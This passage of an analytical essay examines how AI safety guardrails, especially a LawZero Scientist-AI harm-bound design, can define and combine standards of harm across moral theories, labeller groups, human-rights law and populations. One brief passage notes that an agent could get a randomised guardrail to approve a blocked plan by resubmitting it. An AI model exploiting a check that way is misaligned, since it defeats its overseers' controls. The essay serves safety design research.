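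P(strict | D) / P(lenient | D) = (0.3 / 0.7) × P(D | strict) / P(D | lenient) = 0.3 / 0.7

because both theories give the data the same probability. The divergence between them is zero, so a million more observations would still leave the system at 70% and 30%.

A guardrail that averages the theories puts the probability of harm at 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The cautious rule compares the two products, 0 for the lenient theory and 0.27 for the strict one, and uses the strict theory's figure of 0.9 because its product is larger. If the limit were 0.5, the averaging guardrail would allow the joke and the cautious one would block it.

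Propositions 3.1 and 3.3, which rule out duplicates, don't cover this pair of theories. Proposition 4.5 allows duplicates and gives the same bound of 0.9 as long as *c* is no more than 0.3. So if either theory is right about harm, the true probability is still at most 0.9. But with this pair, the guardrail can no longer become less cautious with experience. The pharmacy's guardrail will approve the new drug after enough healthy patients, whereas no number of jokes with fully documented effects will change the verdict on the next joke.

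A prior far below 30% is enough for the strict theory to have this effect. If the probability of harm is exactly zero under the lenient theory, the product rule selects the strict figure however small the strict theory's prior is. If the lenient figure is 1%, a prior of about 1.1% is enough. The rule can also exclude every option. When a patient asks about contraception, answering may count as a harm under one theory and refusing may count as a harm under another, so a guardrail that uses the more pessimistic theory for each option would reject both.

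LawZero's newer guardrail uses the predictor's own estimate, which averages over theories, but a strict theory can still block the joke even when its prior is low. This is because the guardrail measures the relative increase in the odds of harm, which largely cancels out the prior. Suppose both theories put the chance of an insult at 1% if the chatbot withholds the joke. With a 30% prior on the strict theory, releasing the joke raises the probability of H from 0.3% to 27%, a Δ of about 4.8. With a 1% prior, the probability rises from 0.01% to 0.9%, and Δ is still about 4.5. A threshold of 2 would block the joke in both cases. Bengio and colleagues want the guardrail to lean towards withholding whenever the evidence leaves open a hazardous reading of H, though their concern is with ambiguity and hidden dangers, not blasphemy. The result also depends on how broadly the designer writes H. If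 H includes unrelated harms that have a 1% probability either way, Δ at the 1% prior drops to about 0.6, and the guardrail allows the joke.

If the data can't change these odds, it matters where they came from. Bengio's 2024 blog post *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* suggests giving each hypothesis a prior proportional to 2^−L, where L is the length of its description in bits. This is a sensible way to favour simple scientific theories. Applied to the joke, it means that the gap between 70% and 30% corresponds to a difference of about 1.2 bits in description length, and that a moral view which takes ten more bits to describe starts with about a thousandth of the probability. Bengio adds that existing human theories have short descriptions because the system can refer to a published text, which would presumably favour moral codes that have a famous book. It's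 hard to see why the length of a moral view's description or the existence of a famous book should bear on whether the joke is harmful.

In science, too, different theories can fit the same evidence. Bengio notes in the same post that even infinite observational data can be consistent with several causal models. If two quantities always rise together, observation alone may not show which one causes the other. An experimenter can often find out by changing one and watching the other. That doesn't help with the joke, because the two theories predict the same result for every experiment, including publishing the joke.

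### Harm and recorded harm

The harm-bounds paper describes a nearly parallel case. Suppose one theory says H is true when harm has occurred, and a rival says H is true when someone has recorded a harm. While the records are accurate, the theories make identical predictions, so the odds between them stay at their prior value, as Bengio and colleagues observe. If a nurse then fails to log an injury, the odds shift towards the wrong theory, because the log is the system's only evidence. We therefore shouldn't expect the evidence to favour the true theory, even if the records never contain a mistake. The paper's remedy is to make *c* small enough to keep both theories in consideration. If the true theory counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can then try to block the first attempt.

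Human labels can cause the same problem as the nurse's log. Whenever labellers misjudge a case, their labels become evidence for the theory that harm is whatever labellers call harm. At the hospital, a doctor can examine the patient and find a broken arm that the log omits. But once we know everything about how people reacted to the joke, we have nothing comparable left to examine, unless moral judgment is itself a way of finding things out.

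### Labels from two populations

If two populations label examples of harm differently, giving a system more of those examples won't show whose idea of harm is right, even if the system fits the labels well. The harm-bounds paper assumes some source of information about harm but leaves its construction to future work, and it calls labelling large numbers of examples by hand impractical. Bengio also opposed relying on labelled examples in his 2024 post, arguing that a system would too easily overfit the labels.

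In the earlier example, 60% of one group and 2% of another call the gift of a clock harmful. If a developer hires equal numbers of labellers from each group and pools their answers, the system learns that the label "harmful" has a probability of 31%. This is the share of labellers who call the gift harmful, so it correctly forecasts what the next labeller will say. A guardrail that uses it as P(H) treats it as a risk, as though the clock were a drug that injures 31 in every 100 patients, even though nobody is uncertain about what the clock will do.

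That share depends on whom the developer hires. If three-quarters of the labellers come from the stricter group, it rises to 45.5%, and if one-quarter do, it falls to 16.5%. A guardrail with a 30% limit would block the clock in the first case and allow it in the second, although nothing about clocks or their recipients has changed. More labels don't help. Collecting 10,000 from an even mix would give the share to within about one percentage point, but it would still be the wrong figure to use as a risk.

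Evidence can at least reveal that there are two standards. If each label comes with the labeller's group, a theory with separate rates of 60% and 2% predicts the labels far better than a theory with a single rate of 31%. A hundred labels, half from each group, would typically favour the two-rate theory by a factor of more than ten billion. So the system could quickly learn how often each group objects to clocks. But it would still need a rule from outside the labels for turning the two rates into one decision.

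*Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) shows how much detail such a model can capture. The researchers collected judgments from 101 people on 300 scenarios in which someone kills, deceives or breaks the law. Participants could blame the act, support it or stay neutral. The system, COMETH, groups scenarios by how these verdicts divide, and so learns which contexts make an act more or less acceptable. Because it uses the whole distribution of verdicts, it can distinguish a scenario that splits people between blame and support from one that leaves them all neutral, which an average score might not. This is useful information about people's judgments, but a developer who treated the share of "blame" verdicts as a probability of harm would build the same mistake into the guardrail as in the clock example.

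### "Someone said that torture is wrong"

LawZero's design stores a sentence such as "torture is wrong" as a communication act, labelled with its source and date, to separate what people say from what is true. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a Flat Earth Society web page which states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The predictor treats it as certain that the society made the claim, but can give the claim itself a negligible probability because it conflicts with nearly everything else in the data.

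The design requires the system to consider "x is true" as a possible explanation whenever somebody asserts x, so that it can get from records to facts. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to keep such facts because they explain a lot at once. If a compound has a certain property, that fact explains many reports by different chemists, in different languages and years. A theory without the fact has to explain each report separately.

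It's less clear that this works for "torture is wrong". Millions of people have said so, and its truth might explain why. But the pain torture causes, human sympathy, religious teaching, and the usefulness of rules against cruelty could also explain their statements. Curry and colleagues tested one such explanation, the theory of morality as cooperation. If these causes alone predict the statements just as well, then adding the wrongness of torture to the model doesn't improve its predictions, and the probability that torture is wrong stays at its prior value.

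Bengio and colleagues anticipate the objection that their method takes sides in philosophy. They reply that everyone can agree on whether a given person said "torture is wrong", whatever their view of morality. This is a good defence of the records, but the explanatory variables are harder to keep neutral. The paper classes "Red is the best color" as an invalid statement because it expresses a preference and has no truth value until someone rewrites it as a claim about who prefers red. Whoever builds the system therefore has to decide whether "torture is wrong" should get its own variable, as a factual claim about the Earth does, or be treated as invalid like the remark about red.

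Bengio and colleagues say that if contested moral claims are in fact definitely true or false, the Scientist AI has no guarantee of converging on the moral truth, any more than human scientists do. Their argument for the predictor's accuracy covers only claims that are definitely true or false. A designer who wants that assurance should therefore write H as a description ("the user is hospitalised") rather than a moral verdict ("the user is wronged").

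### What a predictor could learn on each view of morality

The paper doesn't work through the main positions in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true. These positions have quite different implications for the design.

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If they are right, and the harmfulness of the joke is a fact of this kind, at most one of the two theories about it is correct, and 70% and 30% can be reasonable degrees of belief in them. The predictor could improve on these numbers only if moral facts affect the data. If they don't, its probabilities could stay at 70% and 30% even with data on every consequence of the joke.

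For metaethical relativists, a moral claim is true or false only relative to the standards of some group. On this view, the strict and lenient theories don't contradict each other, since the joke can be harmful by one community's standards and harmless by another's. Asking for the probability that it is harmful without naming a community is like asking for the probability that it's noon without naming a time zone. The predictor could learn each community's standards very accurately from laws, sermons, surveys and everyday behaviour, if someone had decided which of these determines the standard when they conflict. But it couldn't learn which community's standards should govern a web page that both communities read. Relativism alone doesn't imply that we should apply local standards, and whether it gives us any reason to be tolerant is a separate question.

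Non-cognitivists think moral sentences express attitudes, and on the simplest version of this view, those sentences are neither true nor false. "Torture is wrong" is then like "Red is the best color", and the 70% and 30% aren't probabilities of anything. The predictor could still learn who condemns the joke, how strongly, and what might change their minds. H would have to describe something definite, such as severe distress in at least 1,000 readers, and choosing that description would express the attitudes of the people who chose it.

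Realists have a good reply to the two-theory argument, which is that it relies on too narrow an idea of evidence. People form moral views partly by observing consequences, but they also test principles against cases, notice contradictions, imagine themselves in someone else's position, and sometimes change their minds. People in a slaveholding society that respects property may come to see that they have no consistent reason for treating some people as owners and others as things. If careful reflection tends to lead towards the truth, the strict and lenient theories do predict different observations, because each implies that well-informed people who consider everyone's side will move towards it over time. A predictor could look for such movement in centuries of moral argument. It could also lower the probability of views that depend on factual mistakes.

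This reply undermines the assumption that the two theories predict the same observations, but it doesn't guarantee that evidence will show which is right. Suppose reflective people do converge on the strict view. A sceptic can propose a third theory, on which human psychology leads reflective people to the strict view even though the lenient one is true. This theory predicts the same convergence as the strict theory, so observing it doesn't change the odds between them. The realist can answer that physics faces similar doubts, since all our instruments might mislead us in the same way, and physicists simply give that idea a very low prior. That seems fair, but physicists can check one instrument against another that works on a different principle, while we check moral reflection mainly by reflecting further.

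Existing surveys provide little evidence about who is right. Visitors to the Moral Machine, for example, made quick choices in an online game. Evidence of what people believe after reflection would have to come from people who had heard the other side's arguments and had time to reconsider, ideally in several societies.

A developer persuaded by the realist could write H as "something seriously wrong has happened" and leave the predictor to work out what that covers. But LawZero's argument for accuracy might not apply to such an H, and nobody could independently check the answers. In the more modest approach of Bengio's 2024 post, people would first describe in ordinary language the kind of harm they care about, perhaps through a democratic process or by using the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the AI would then consider all the plausible interpretations. Evidence can favour one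 interpretation of a word in the text, such as "torture", over another, because rival interpretations predict different things about drafting records, court rulings and ordinary usage. But people have to choose the text before evidence can help in this way.

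## Can human rights supply a shared core?

Developers who want a shared core could take it from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1948. Its 30 articles cover life, liberty, privacy, freedom of expression, an adequate standard of living and much else. A developer could define H as "someone suffers a human-rights violation" and use the same H in every country.

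### The case for using rights

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that people hold many reasonable but conflicting views about value, so even someone who had found the true moral theory couldn't expect to convince everybody else. Building AI around that theory would impose it on people who reject it. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people with different views can accept. Human rights are a promising source of such principles because most people, wherever they live, think individuals deserve some protection from violence.

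Gabriel also considers matching AI to each society's own principles of justice, but finds that this works only up to a point. A society may support oppressive practices, and even decent societies come into conflict because they disagree about what is right. AI may also turn out to be a global technology that is hard to divide by territory.

Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* that most researchers in their field, AI fairness, work in the West and build Western values into products that people use everywhere, usually without saying so. A public list of rights would at least make the values explicit, so that the people affected could dispute them. Many of those people have already claimed human rights for themselves, including Indigenous movements and the protesters of the Arab Spring.

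A developer who adopts the list also gives up some power, because somebody else wrote it. According to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026), Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, made this point in an open letter in September 2026. He wrote that no company should decide alone which risks the world has to accept, and that people should judge AI primarily by its impact on human rights. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) argues more broadly that law can help specify how AI should behave, as a supplement to other methods.

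*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) is more sceptical of official endorsements. When governments endorse "human-centered values" for AI, they record a compromise among negotiators with unequal power, which doesn't show that anyone can encode such values coherently. The same could be true of rights treaties, which diplomats also negotiated. But a compromise may be what a shared core needs, provided the parties agreed to something definite.

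### Declarations, treaties and reservations

The Universal Declaration is a resolution, so the states that voted for it took on no treaty obligations. Forty-eight states voted for it, none voted against, and eight abstained, including the Soviet Union, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule and had no vote.

Binding treaties followed in 1966, when the General Assembly adopted the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. Each binds the states that have ratified it, which number more than 170. China signed the first in 1998 but has not ratified it, and the United States has not ratified the second, which it signed in 1977. Some rules have become customary international law, which also binds states that have not ratified the treaties. Lawyers widely accept that the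 bans on slavery and torture have this status, but they disagree about how much of the Declaration does.

Committees of experts publish guidance on what the treaties mean. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) describes how this guidance can matter without being binding. The economic and social covenant recognises a right to an adequate standard of living, "including" several listed goods. Water isn't on the list, but in 2002 the responsible committee concluded that "including" left the list open, and that people have a right to water. A developer who uses the treaties must therefore decide whether to use the committees' readings as well.

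Ratification also overstates agreement, because a state can attach a reservation stating that it doesn't accept the legal effect of some provision. When the United States ratified the civil and political covenant in 1992, it reserved the right to execute people for crimes they committed before turning 18, which the covenant forbids. It also declined to restrict speech that its constitution protects, although Article 20 requires states to ban incitement to national, racial or religious hatred. Saudi Arabia joined the convention on discrimination against women in 2000 with a reservation that it need not observe any term that conflicts with Islamic law. The totals of ratifying states include both countries. Treaty law prohibits reservations that defeat a treaty's object and purpose, but often no court has the power to strike them out, and other governments can do little more than file objections.

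Reservations are useful to someone writing H because they show which provisions a government would not accept even when it wanted credit for joining. A developer could remove heavily reserved provisions from the core. The core would then be smaller and reflect agreement more accurately, but the governments with the most to hide would decide what to leave out. Even a ratification without reservations is evidence only of what a government accepted. Its people may want more protection than that, or less, and the surveys of moral agreement described earlier would be better evidence of their views.

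### The anthropologists' objection

Some of the earliest criticism came before the Declaration was finished. The American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* (1947) asked how a declaration could apply to all human beings if it expressed only the values of Western Europe and America. Melville Herskovits, who wrote it, argued that people develop their personalities through their culture, so respecting individuals requires respecting cultures too. He also argued that science has found no way to rank cultures, and that values are relative to the culture they come from, so a declaration based on one culture's moral code applies less well to people from other cultures.

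Herskovits had good reason to worry, because European powers had used talk of a civilising mission to take over other people's countries, and many still held colonies in 1947. But even if nobody can rank cultures, it doesn't follow that we should respect them all, since respect is itself a value that some cultures reject. The statement also proposed a "world-wide" standard of its own, that a person is free only when he lives as his society defines freedom. This offers nothing to someone whose society defines him as a slave. Herskovits hoped that a people's underlying cultural values would restrain a government that oppressed its citizens or conquered its neighbours. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory* (2019), a set of course notes, cites that passage as a sign of how hard it is to believe in human rights while refusing to judge other societies.

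The American Anthropological Association later changed its position when its members voted for the *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights* (1999), which takes the Universal Declaration as a baseline and adds collective rights. It defends people's right to live by their own culture as long as they don't reduce others' ability to do the same, a condition that would exclude slavery. The association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* keeps that commitment but describes earlier attempts to write down human rights as culture-bound, and opposes any jurisdiction imposing its own interpretation on another. So the association now accepts a common list of rights, and much of its concern is about who interprets it.

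Prabhakaran and colleagues add a historical reply. The committee that drafted the Universal Declaration included members from China, Chile, Lebanon, India and the Soviet Union, and newly independent states helped shape the 1966 covenants. Western governments have sometimes used human rights as a political weapon, but anti-colonial movements also used them to resist those governments. People can have good reasons to accept an idea that originated elsewhere.

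### Asian values

In the 1990s several Asian governments argued that the international list of human rights gave too much weight to individual liberty and too little to community, order and economic development. Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Mahathir Mohamad of Malaysia were the best-known advocates of this "Asian values" argument. Southeast Asian legislators put a mild version of it into the *Kuala Lumpur Declaration on Human Rights* (1993), which calls for a balance between individual rights and duties to the community.

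Ministers from across Asia met in Bangkok in the spring of 1993 to prepare for a world conference on human rights. The Independent reported the Thai prime minister's view that changes in practice "must emerge primarily from within". The meeting adopted the *Final Declaration of the Regional Meeting for Asia* (1993), usually known as the *Bangkok Declaration*. The *Bangkok Declaration* accepts that human rights are universal, but states that they should be considered with "national and regional particularities" and differences of history, culture and religion in mind. It also opposes using human rights to apply political pressure.

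Many Asians disagreed with their governments. Green Left's *Human rights* reports that non-governmental organisations from the region issued their own statement before the ministers did, arguing that human rights concern everyone and that foreign support for activists doesn't infringe national sovereignty. Five years later, the *Asian Human Rights Charter* (1998) called the theory of Asian values "a thin disguise" for authoritarianism. This matters for a harm standard because a large part of a country's population may reject what its government calls "local values".

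The World Conference on Human Rights' *Vienna Declaration and Programme of Action* (1993), which 171 states adopted by consensus that June, affirms that the universality of human rights is beyond question. It repeats Bangkok's language about national and regional particularities, but adds that states have a duty to protect all human rights whatever their political, economic and cultural systems. It also encourages states to keep their reservations narrow and review them regularly. Both sides could claim some success, because the wording rules out the claim that a right doesn't apply in Asia but leaves room to argue about what the right requires there. A guardrail can't estimate P(H) without an answer to what the right requires.

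### Agreement for different reasons

The Vienna text gives no single philosophical foundation for human rights, and defenders of a shared core see this as a strength. The philosopher John Rawls used the term "overlapping consensus" for an agreement on political principles among people who support them for different religious or philosophical reasons. He contrasted it with a truce that lasts only while neither side can win. In an overlapping consensus, each side would keep the principles even if it became more powerful, because it thinks they are right.

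In the 1990s the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor applied this idea to human rights, in an essay on what an "unforced consensus" between civilisations would look like. Taylor separated a norm of conduct, such as a ban on torture, from the legal form that enforces it and from the beliefs that justify it. Western countries usually enforce such norms through rights that an individual can claim in court, and justify them by the dignity of the person. Taylor gave the example of a reformist Buddhist movement in Thailand that instead based its support for democracy and human rights on a commitment to non-violence. Its members could agree with a Western liberal about how a government should treat people without sharing the liberal's view of human nature.

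This suits a guardrail well because H describes an outcome, so a system can estimate the probability that somebody will be tortured without a theory of why torture is wrong. The reasons still matter in hard cases. Someone who believes human life is sacred and someone who wants to reduce suffering will both condemn murder, but they may disagree about whether a doctor who helps a dying patient end her life has harmed her. If they do, they will define H differently even though both accept "the right to life".

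Jack Donnelly, a political scientist, calls human rights "relatively universal". As Prabhakaran and colleagues explain, Donnelly sees the Universal Declaration as a minimal response to values found across cultures and to the dangers that modern institutions pose to human dignity. He considers it universal for people who live with modern states and markets, but doesn't claim that every society in history recognised it. He also expects agreement to weaken as the questions get more specific. Nearly everyone may accept the concept of a right, but there are several defensible conceptions of it, each with many possible implementations. For example, "people may take part in government" is a concept, and an electoral system is an implementation. An H that gives yes-or-no answers can't stay at the level of concepts, where agreement is strongest.

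A real consensus can also cover only a few rights. Rawls's list of the human rights that all decent societies must respect included life, freedom from slavery, some liberty of conscience, personal property and equal treatment under the law, but left out much of the Universal Declaration. Gabriel finds a similar trade-off. Negative rights, which forbid interference, have wide support but give little guidance on what an AI should aim for, while positive rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have much less support.

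### Can rights do a guardrail's work?

*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2022) is the most detailed attempt to use rights as safety constraints. Bajgar and Horenovsky propose that civilian AI systems predict which plans might violate negative rights, such as the rights to life and property, and eliminate those plans before acting. They leave positive rights to governments because they see no reason why every AI system should have to provide pensions. Guardrails suit negative rights because they can block harmful actions but can't provide services such as hospitals.

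Bajgar and Horenovsky expect governments to agree on this more easily than on rights in general, since even an authoritarian regime doesn't want dangerous AI attacking people in its streets. That seems right for an AI that nobody controls, but less convincing for one that does what the regime wants, such as identifying dissidents.

Most human-rights law also addresses states. The UN's 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights give companies a responsibility to respect human rights, but the principles aren't a treaty. In 2025 a UN working group called on states and businesses to apply them when buying and deploying AI, according to ReliefWeb's *Procurement and deployment of artificial intelligence must be aligned with human rights*. The designer of a guardrail can partly avoid the problem by describing what happens to the victim, regardless of who has the legal duty, but she can't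 simply copy the legal definitions. Under the UN Convention against Torture, severe pain counts as torture only if a public official inflicts it, instigates it or consents to it. An H that used this definition would miss a criminal gang's torture of a hostage, and perhaps torture by an AI acting on its own.

Rights also conflict. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of free expression against privacy and free movement against public health. If a journalist asks an AI to help publish a politician's medical records, helping interferes with the politician's privacy, and refusing may hinder the journalist's freedom of expression. When H counts every interference with any right, both helping and refusing can exceed the limit, as happened with the contraception question under two theories of harm.

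Courts avoid this deadlock by treating most rights as qualified, meaning that the authorities may limit them for a good enough reason. The ban on torture is one of the few absolute rights. The civil and political covenant has a wider list of rights that a state may not suspend even in a national emergency, including life, freedom from torture and slavery, recognition as a person before the law, and freedom of thought and religion. A developer looking for a smaller core could start with this list, since the drafters already singled out these rights. They would still need interpretation, because the covenant forbids only "arbitrary" killing and allows some limits on how people practise their religion.

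Other harms violate no listed right. Bajgar and Horenovsky mention mildly offensive behaviour, which would include the gift of a clock. They also note that the law protects things such as competition and financial stability, which a guardrail would have to cover separately. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* summarises a UN report of June 2026 that asks governments to look for harms to whole groups that build up over many decisions and are hard to see in any single one. Prabhakaran and colleagues accept that rights don't cover everything, and argue only that respecting them is necessary for ethical AI. That is enough for a shared core, but a developer who wants protection against the remaining harms will need another source of rules for those.

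### Freedom of expression as a yes-or-no event

Suppose an education ministry in a European country uses an AI agent that proposes ordering online shops to stop selling a sex-education book for teenagers. The designer wants H to capture violations of freedom of expression, and might first try "someone prevents another person from publishing an opinion". This wording is clear and would block the order, but it would also block a court from stopping a libel, because it counts every interference as a violation.

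The designer could copy the legal test instead. Under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a public authority may restrict expression if the restriction has a basis in law, serves one of several listed aims, such as protecting health or morals, and is "necessary in a democratic society". H then becomes "a public authority restricts expression and fails at least one of these conditions". Reading statutes largely settles the first condition, and the second depends on the ministry's aim. The third requires somebody to judge whether protecting teenagers from this book is worth the loss of free expression.

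Some invented numbers show how much depends on that judgment. Say there is a 95% chance that the order meets the first condition and, if it does, a 95% chance that it meets the second. A strict judge of necessity might give it a 60% chance of passing the third, and a lenient judge 90%. The probability of a violation is then

strict: 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.6 ≈ 0.46

lenient: 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 0.19

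A guardrail with a limit of 30% would block the order under the strict reading and allow it under the lenient one. Better forecasts of the book's effect on its readers might narrow the gap but might not close it, as with the joke about a prophet.

Bajgar and Horenovsky get around this by defining a violation as whatever a particular system of adjudication would judge to be one. H becomes "the court would find a violation". This has a definite answer, at least once the court rules, so it meets the condition that LawZero's argument for accuracy places on H. A predictor could learn to forecast the rulings from past cases. But judges still have to interpret the rights, and the designer chooses which judges. American courts protect a good deal of hateful speech that European courts allow governments to punish, so an order to take down a racist pamphlet could be a violation if the designer chose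 an American court and lawful if the designer chose a European one.

Lawyers also differ over how often human-rights work produces a yes or a no. Bajgar and Horenovsky point out that a final judgment cannot be "maybe". Thais and colleagues observe that practitioners rarely reach such verdicts and more often recommend remedies. They add that it is hard to tell whether a violation has occurred without a very detailed account of the facts. Both descriptions seem accurate. But a guardrail has to produce a yes or no before the action takes place, without the months of evidence and argument that precede a court's judgment.

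### One text with local latitude

The European Court of Human Rights heard a real version of the schoolbook case in *Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976). Richard Handyside, a London publisher, printed 20,000 copies of *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish handbook for children and teenagers with a section on sex. In 1971 the police seized copies under a law against publications that tend to "deprave and corrupt", and the English courts convicted Handyside and had the books destroyed. Translations circulated freely in most member states of the Council of Europe. Even within the United Kingdom, Northern Ireland's authorities took no action, and a prosecution in Scotland ended without a conviction.

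Everyone agreed that the authorities had interfered with Handyside's freedom of expression and that English law allowed it. The court accepted that the aim was to protect the morals of the young, so the remaining question was whether the interference was necessary. The European Commission of Human Rights, which examined cases before they reached the court, had split over how the court should decide this. A minority wanted the court to read the book itself and compare it directly with the Convention. The majority thought the court should ask only whether the English judges had acted reasonably, in good faith and within the discretion the Convention leaves to states.

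The court took a position between the two. It found no uniform European conception of morals, and reasoned that national authorities, who are in constant contact with life in their own countries, are usually better placed than international judges to decide what morals require there. It therefore allowed them a *margin of appreciation*, meaning some room to make their own assessment. This was subject to European supervision, so the court would still check whether the reasons for a restriction were relevant and sufficient. It also held that freedom of expression protects ideas that "offend, shock or disturb". But it didn't accept that the English decision was wrong just because Danish children were free to read the book, and it found no violation by thirteen votes to one.

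For AI, this suggests combining a shared core with a local standard. Everyone would use the same text, each country's institutions would make the first judgment about necessity, and an outside body would overrule judgments that went too far. In the numerical example, the ministry's country could choose a figure between 60% and 90%, but not 99%. The margin would be widest for questions of morals, and it wouldn't apply to torture, which no local reason can justify.

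The shared text can constrain local norms only if the outside check has some force. In *Dudgeon v United Kingdom* (1981), the government defended a law in Northern Ireland that made sex between men a crime, partly by pointing to the strength of local moral feeling. The court accepted that the feeling was real and that the authorities had some discretion. It still found a violation, because the law interfered with a most intimate part of private life, which required especially serious reasons. It also considered that most member states no longer thought such laws necessary. In *Handyside*, similar evidence about other countries had made no difference. A designer who wanted to encode the margin would therefore need to specify when foreign practice counts and how much, and the two judgments don't provide a formula.

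A guardrail also lacks some of the features that made the latitude tolerable. Handyside could argue the case in public, appeal to a higher English court and then go to Strasbourg. A guardrail blocks an answer before anyone has read it, and the user may never find out why. Local morals also change. British authorities let a revised edition circulate soon after the convictions, and according to EachOther's *The Little Red Schoolbook*, the uncensored version came out in the UK in 2014. A guardrail based on the standard of necessity in the 1971 rulings would have kept blocking the book until somebody updated it.

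## What happens if the standard combines many populations?

A developer who doesn't want to pick one society's idea of harm can combine several. Using a distribution of views across populations is attractive because the developer doesn't have to declare anybody wrong. But a guardrail has to allow or block each action, so the developer needs a rule for turning the different standards into one decision, and different rules can give opposite decisions from the same figures.

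### Four populations and two trenches

Suppose an AI agent is planning the route of an internet cable through a region with four populations, which make up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of its people. Route A crosses a hillside where the fourth population buries its dead, and the trench has about a 60% chance of cutting into a grave. The fourth population considers that a serious harm. The other three count only injury and property damage as harms, and both are unlikely on the hillside. Route B follows a road, where the digger has a 4% chance of breaking a water main. All four populations count that as a harm. The fourth also counts damage to the roots of a sacred tree, so by its standard the chance of harm on Route B is 12%.

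All four could accept the same forecasts of what the digger will hit. Their figures differ because each population has its own H:

| Probability of harm, by each population's standard | First (weight 0.4) | Second (0.3) | Third (0.2) | Fourth (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Route B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Say the guardrail blocks any route whose combined figure is above 0.05. The most familiar way to combine the figures is a weighted mean, which for route A is

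0.4 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.071

so the guardrail blocks it. A weighted median lines up the populations from the most lenient to the strictest and takes the figure at which the running total of weights passes one half. That is 0.01 for route A, so the guardrail allows it. The guardrail could also go by the highest figure of any population, which is 0.60, and block the route.

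The weight given to each population matters as much as the rule for combining them. A developer who lets a language model learn ideas of harm from its training data weights populations by how much they write. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) suggest that training a model on more of a population's text should make it represent that population better, and presumably training on less makes it represent that population worse. If the four populations supply 60%, 28%, 10% and 2% of the text, the mean for route A falls to about 0.023 and the guardrail allows the trench.

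| | Weighted mean | Weighted median | Highest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A, weighted by headcount | 0.071, block | 0.01, allow | 0.60, block |
| Route B, weighted by headcount | 0.048, allow | 0.04, allow | 0.12, block |
| Route A, weighted by training text | 0.023, allow | 0.01, allow | 0.60, block |

People's views and the chance that the trench hits a grave are the same in every row. If the other three populations keep their relative sizes, the mean drops below the limit once the fourth population's weight is less than about 6.4%, so whoever sets the weights can decide the case.

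The median works like a vote, exceeding the limit only when populations with at least half the weight put the probability of harm above the limit. A small population can therefore never block anything on its own, however certain it is of being harmed. The mean depends on how high each population's figure is, so the fourth population, with a weight of 10%, can get route A blocked if its figure is above 39%. But like the pooled labels about the clock, the mean isn't the probability of any event on the hillside.

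Using the highest figure resembles the cautious rule in the harm-bounds paper by Bengio and colleagues, but that rule relies on one of the competing theories being true. It applies here only if one of the four populations has the correct definition of harm. If there is no correct definition, the highest figure, 0.60, is only the strictest opinion.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Researchers call the goal of making AI reflect disagreement pluralistic alignment, and Sorensen and colleagues divided it into three kinds. An *Overton pluralistic* model presents every reasonable answer to a question. It is named after the "Overton window", the range of opinions that a public finds acceptable. A *steerable* model faithfully adopts whichever perspective someone specifies, such as a religion or a school of thought. A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as some reference population would.

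An Overton model gives several answers at once, so it can't make the guardrail's decision, which must be either "allow" or "block". It also needs its own harm standard. Sorensen and colleagues say an answer can count as reasonable if significant parts of the population agree with it, but they let developers exclude some answers for other reasons, including safety. Overton pluralism is more useful for writing the answers that a guardrail checks. A chatbot that explains why the fourth population objects to the trench, and why the others don't, would probably get a lower harm figure from all four than one that tells the user to go ahead. But the model could create a false balance by presenting a fringe view as if it had as much support as a mainstream one.

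Much of the technical progress has also been in this area. Lake and colleagues (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argued that ordinary alignment training already pushes models this way. Trained models give less varied but longer answers, each covering what several answers from the model before this training would have covered. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several perspectives. An earlier system needed a group of community-specific models and another model to summarise their answers.

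A distributional guardrail would have to make random decisions. Populations with 90% of the weight would allow route A, so the guardrail would allow it nine times in ten. An agent that could submit the same plan three times would have a 99.9% chance of getting it approved. Sorensen and colleagues warn that this randomness is undesirable when developers need tight control over a system's behaviour. An accurate account of how judgments differ between populations is still useful, because the mean, the median and the maximum are all calculated from it.

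That account is hard to get right. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give the example of two equal groups, one of which prefers an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still predicts the overall figure of 50% exactly. Similarly, in the cable example, a predictor that gave all four populations a figure of 0.071 for route A would reproduce the mean exactly, but a guardrail using the median would then block the route instead of allowing it. Wu and Bodhwani point out that using smaller groups doesn't fully solve the problem, because each group's estimate then rests on fewer people.

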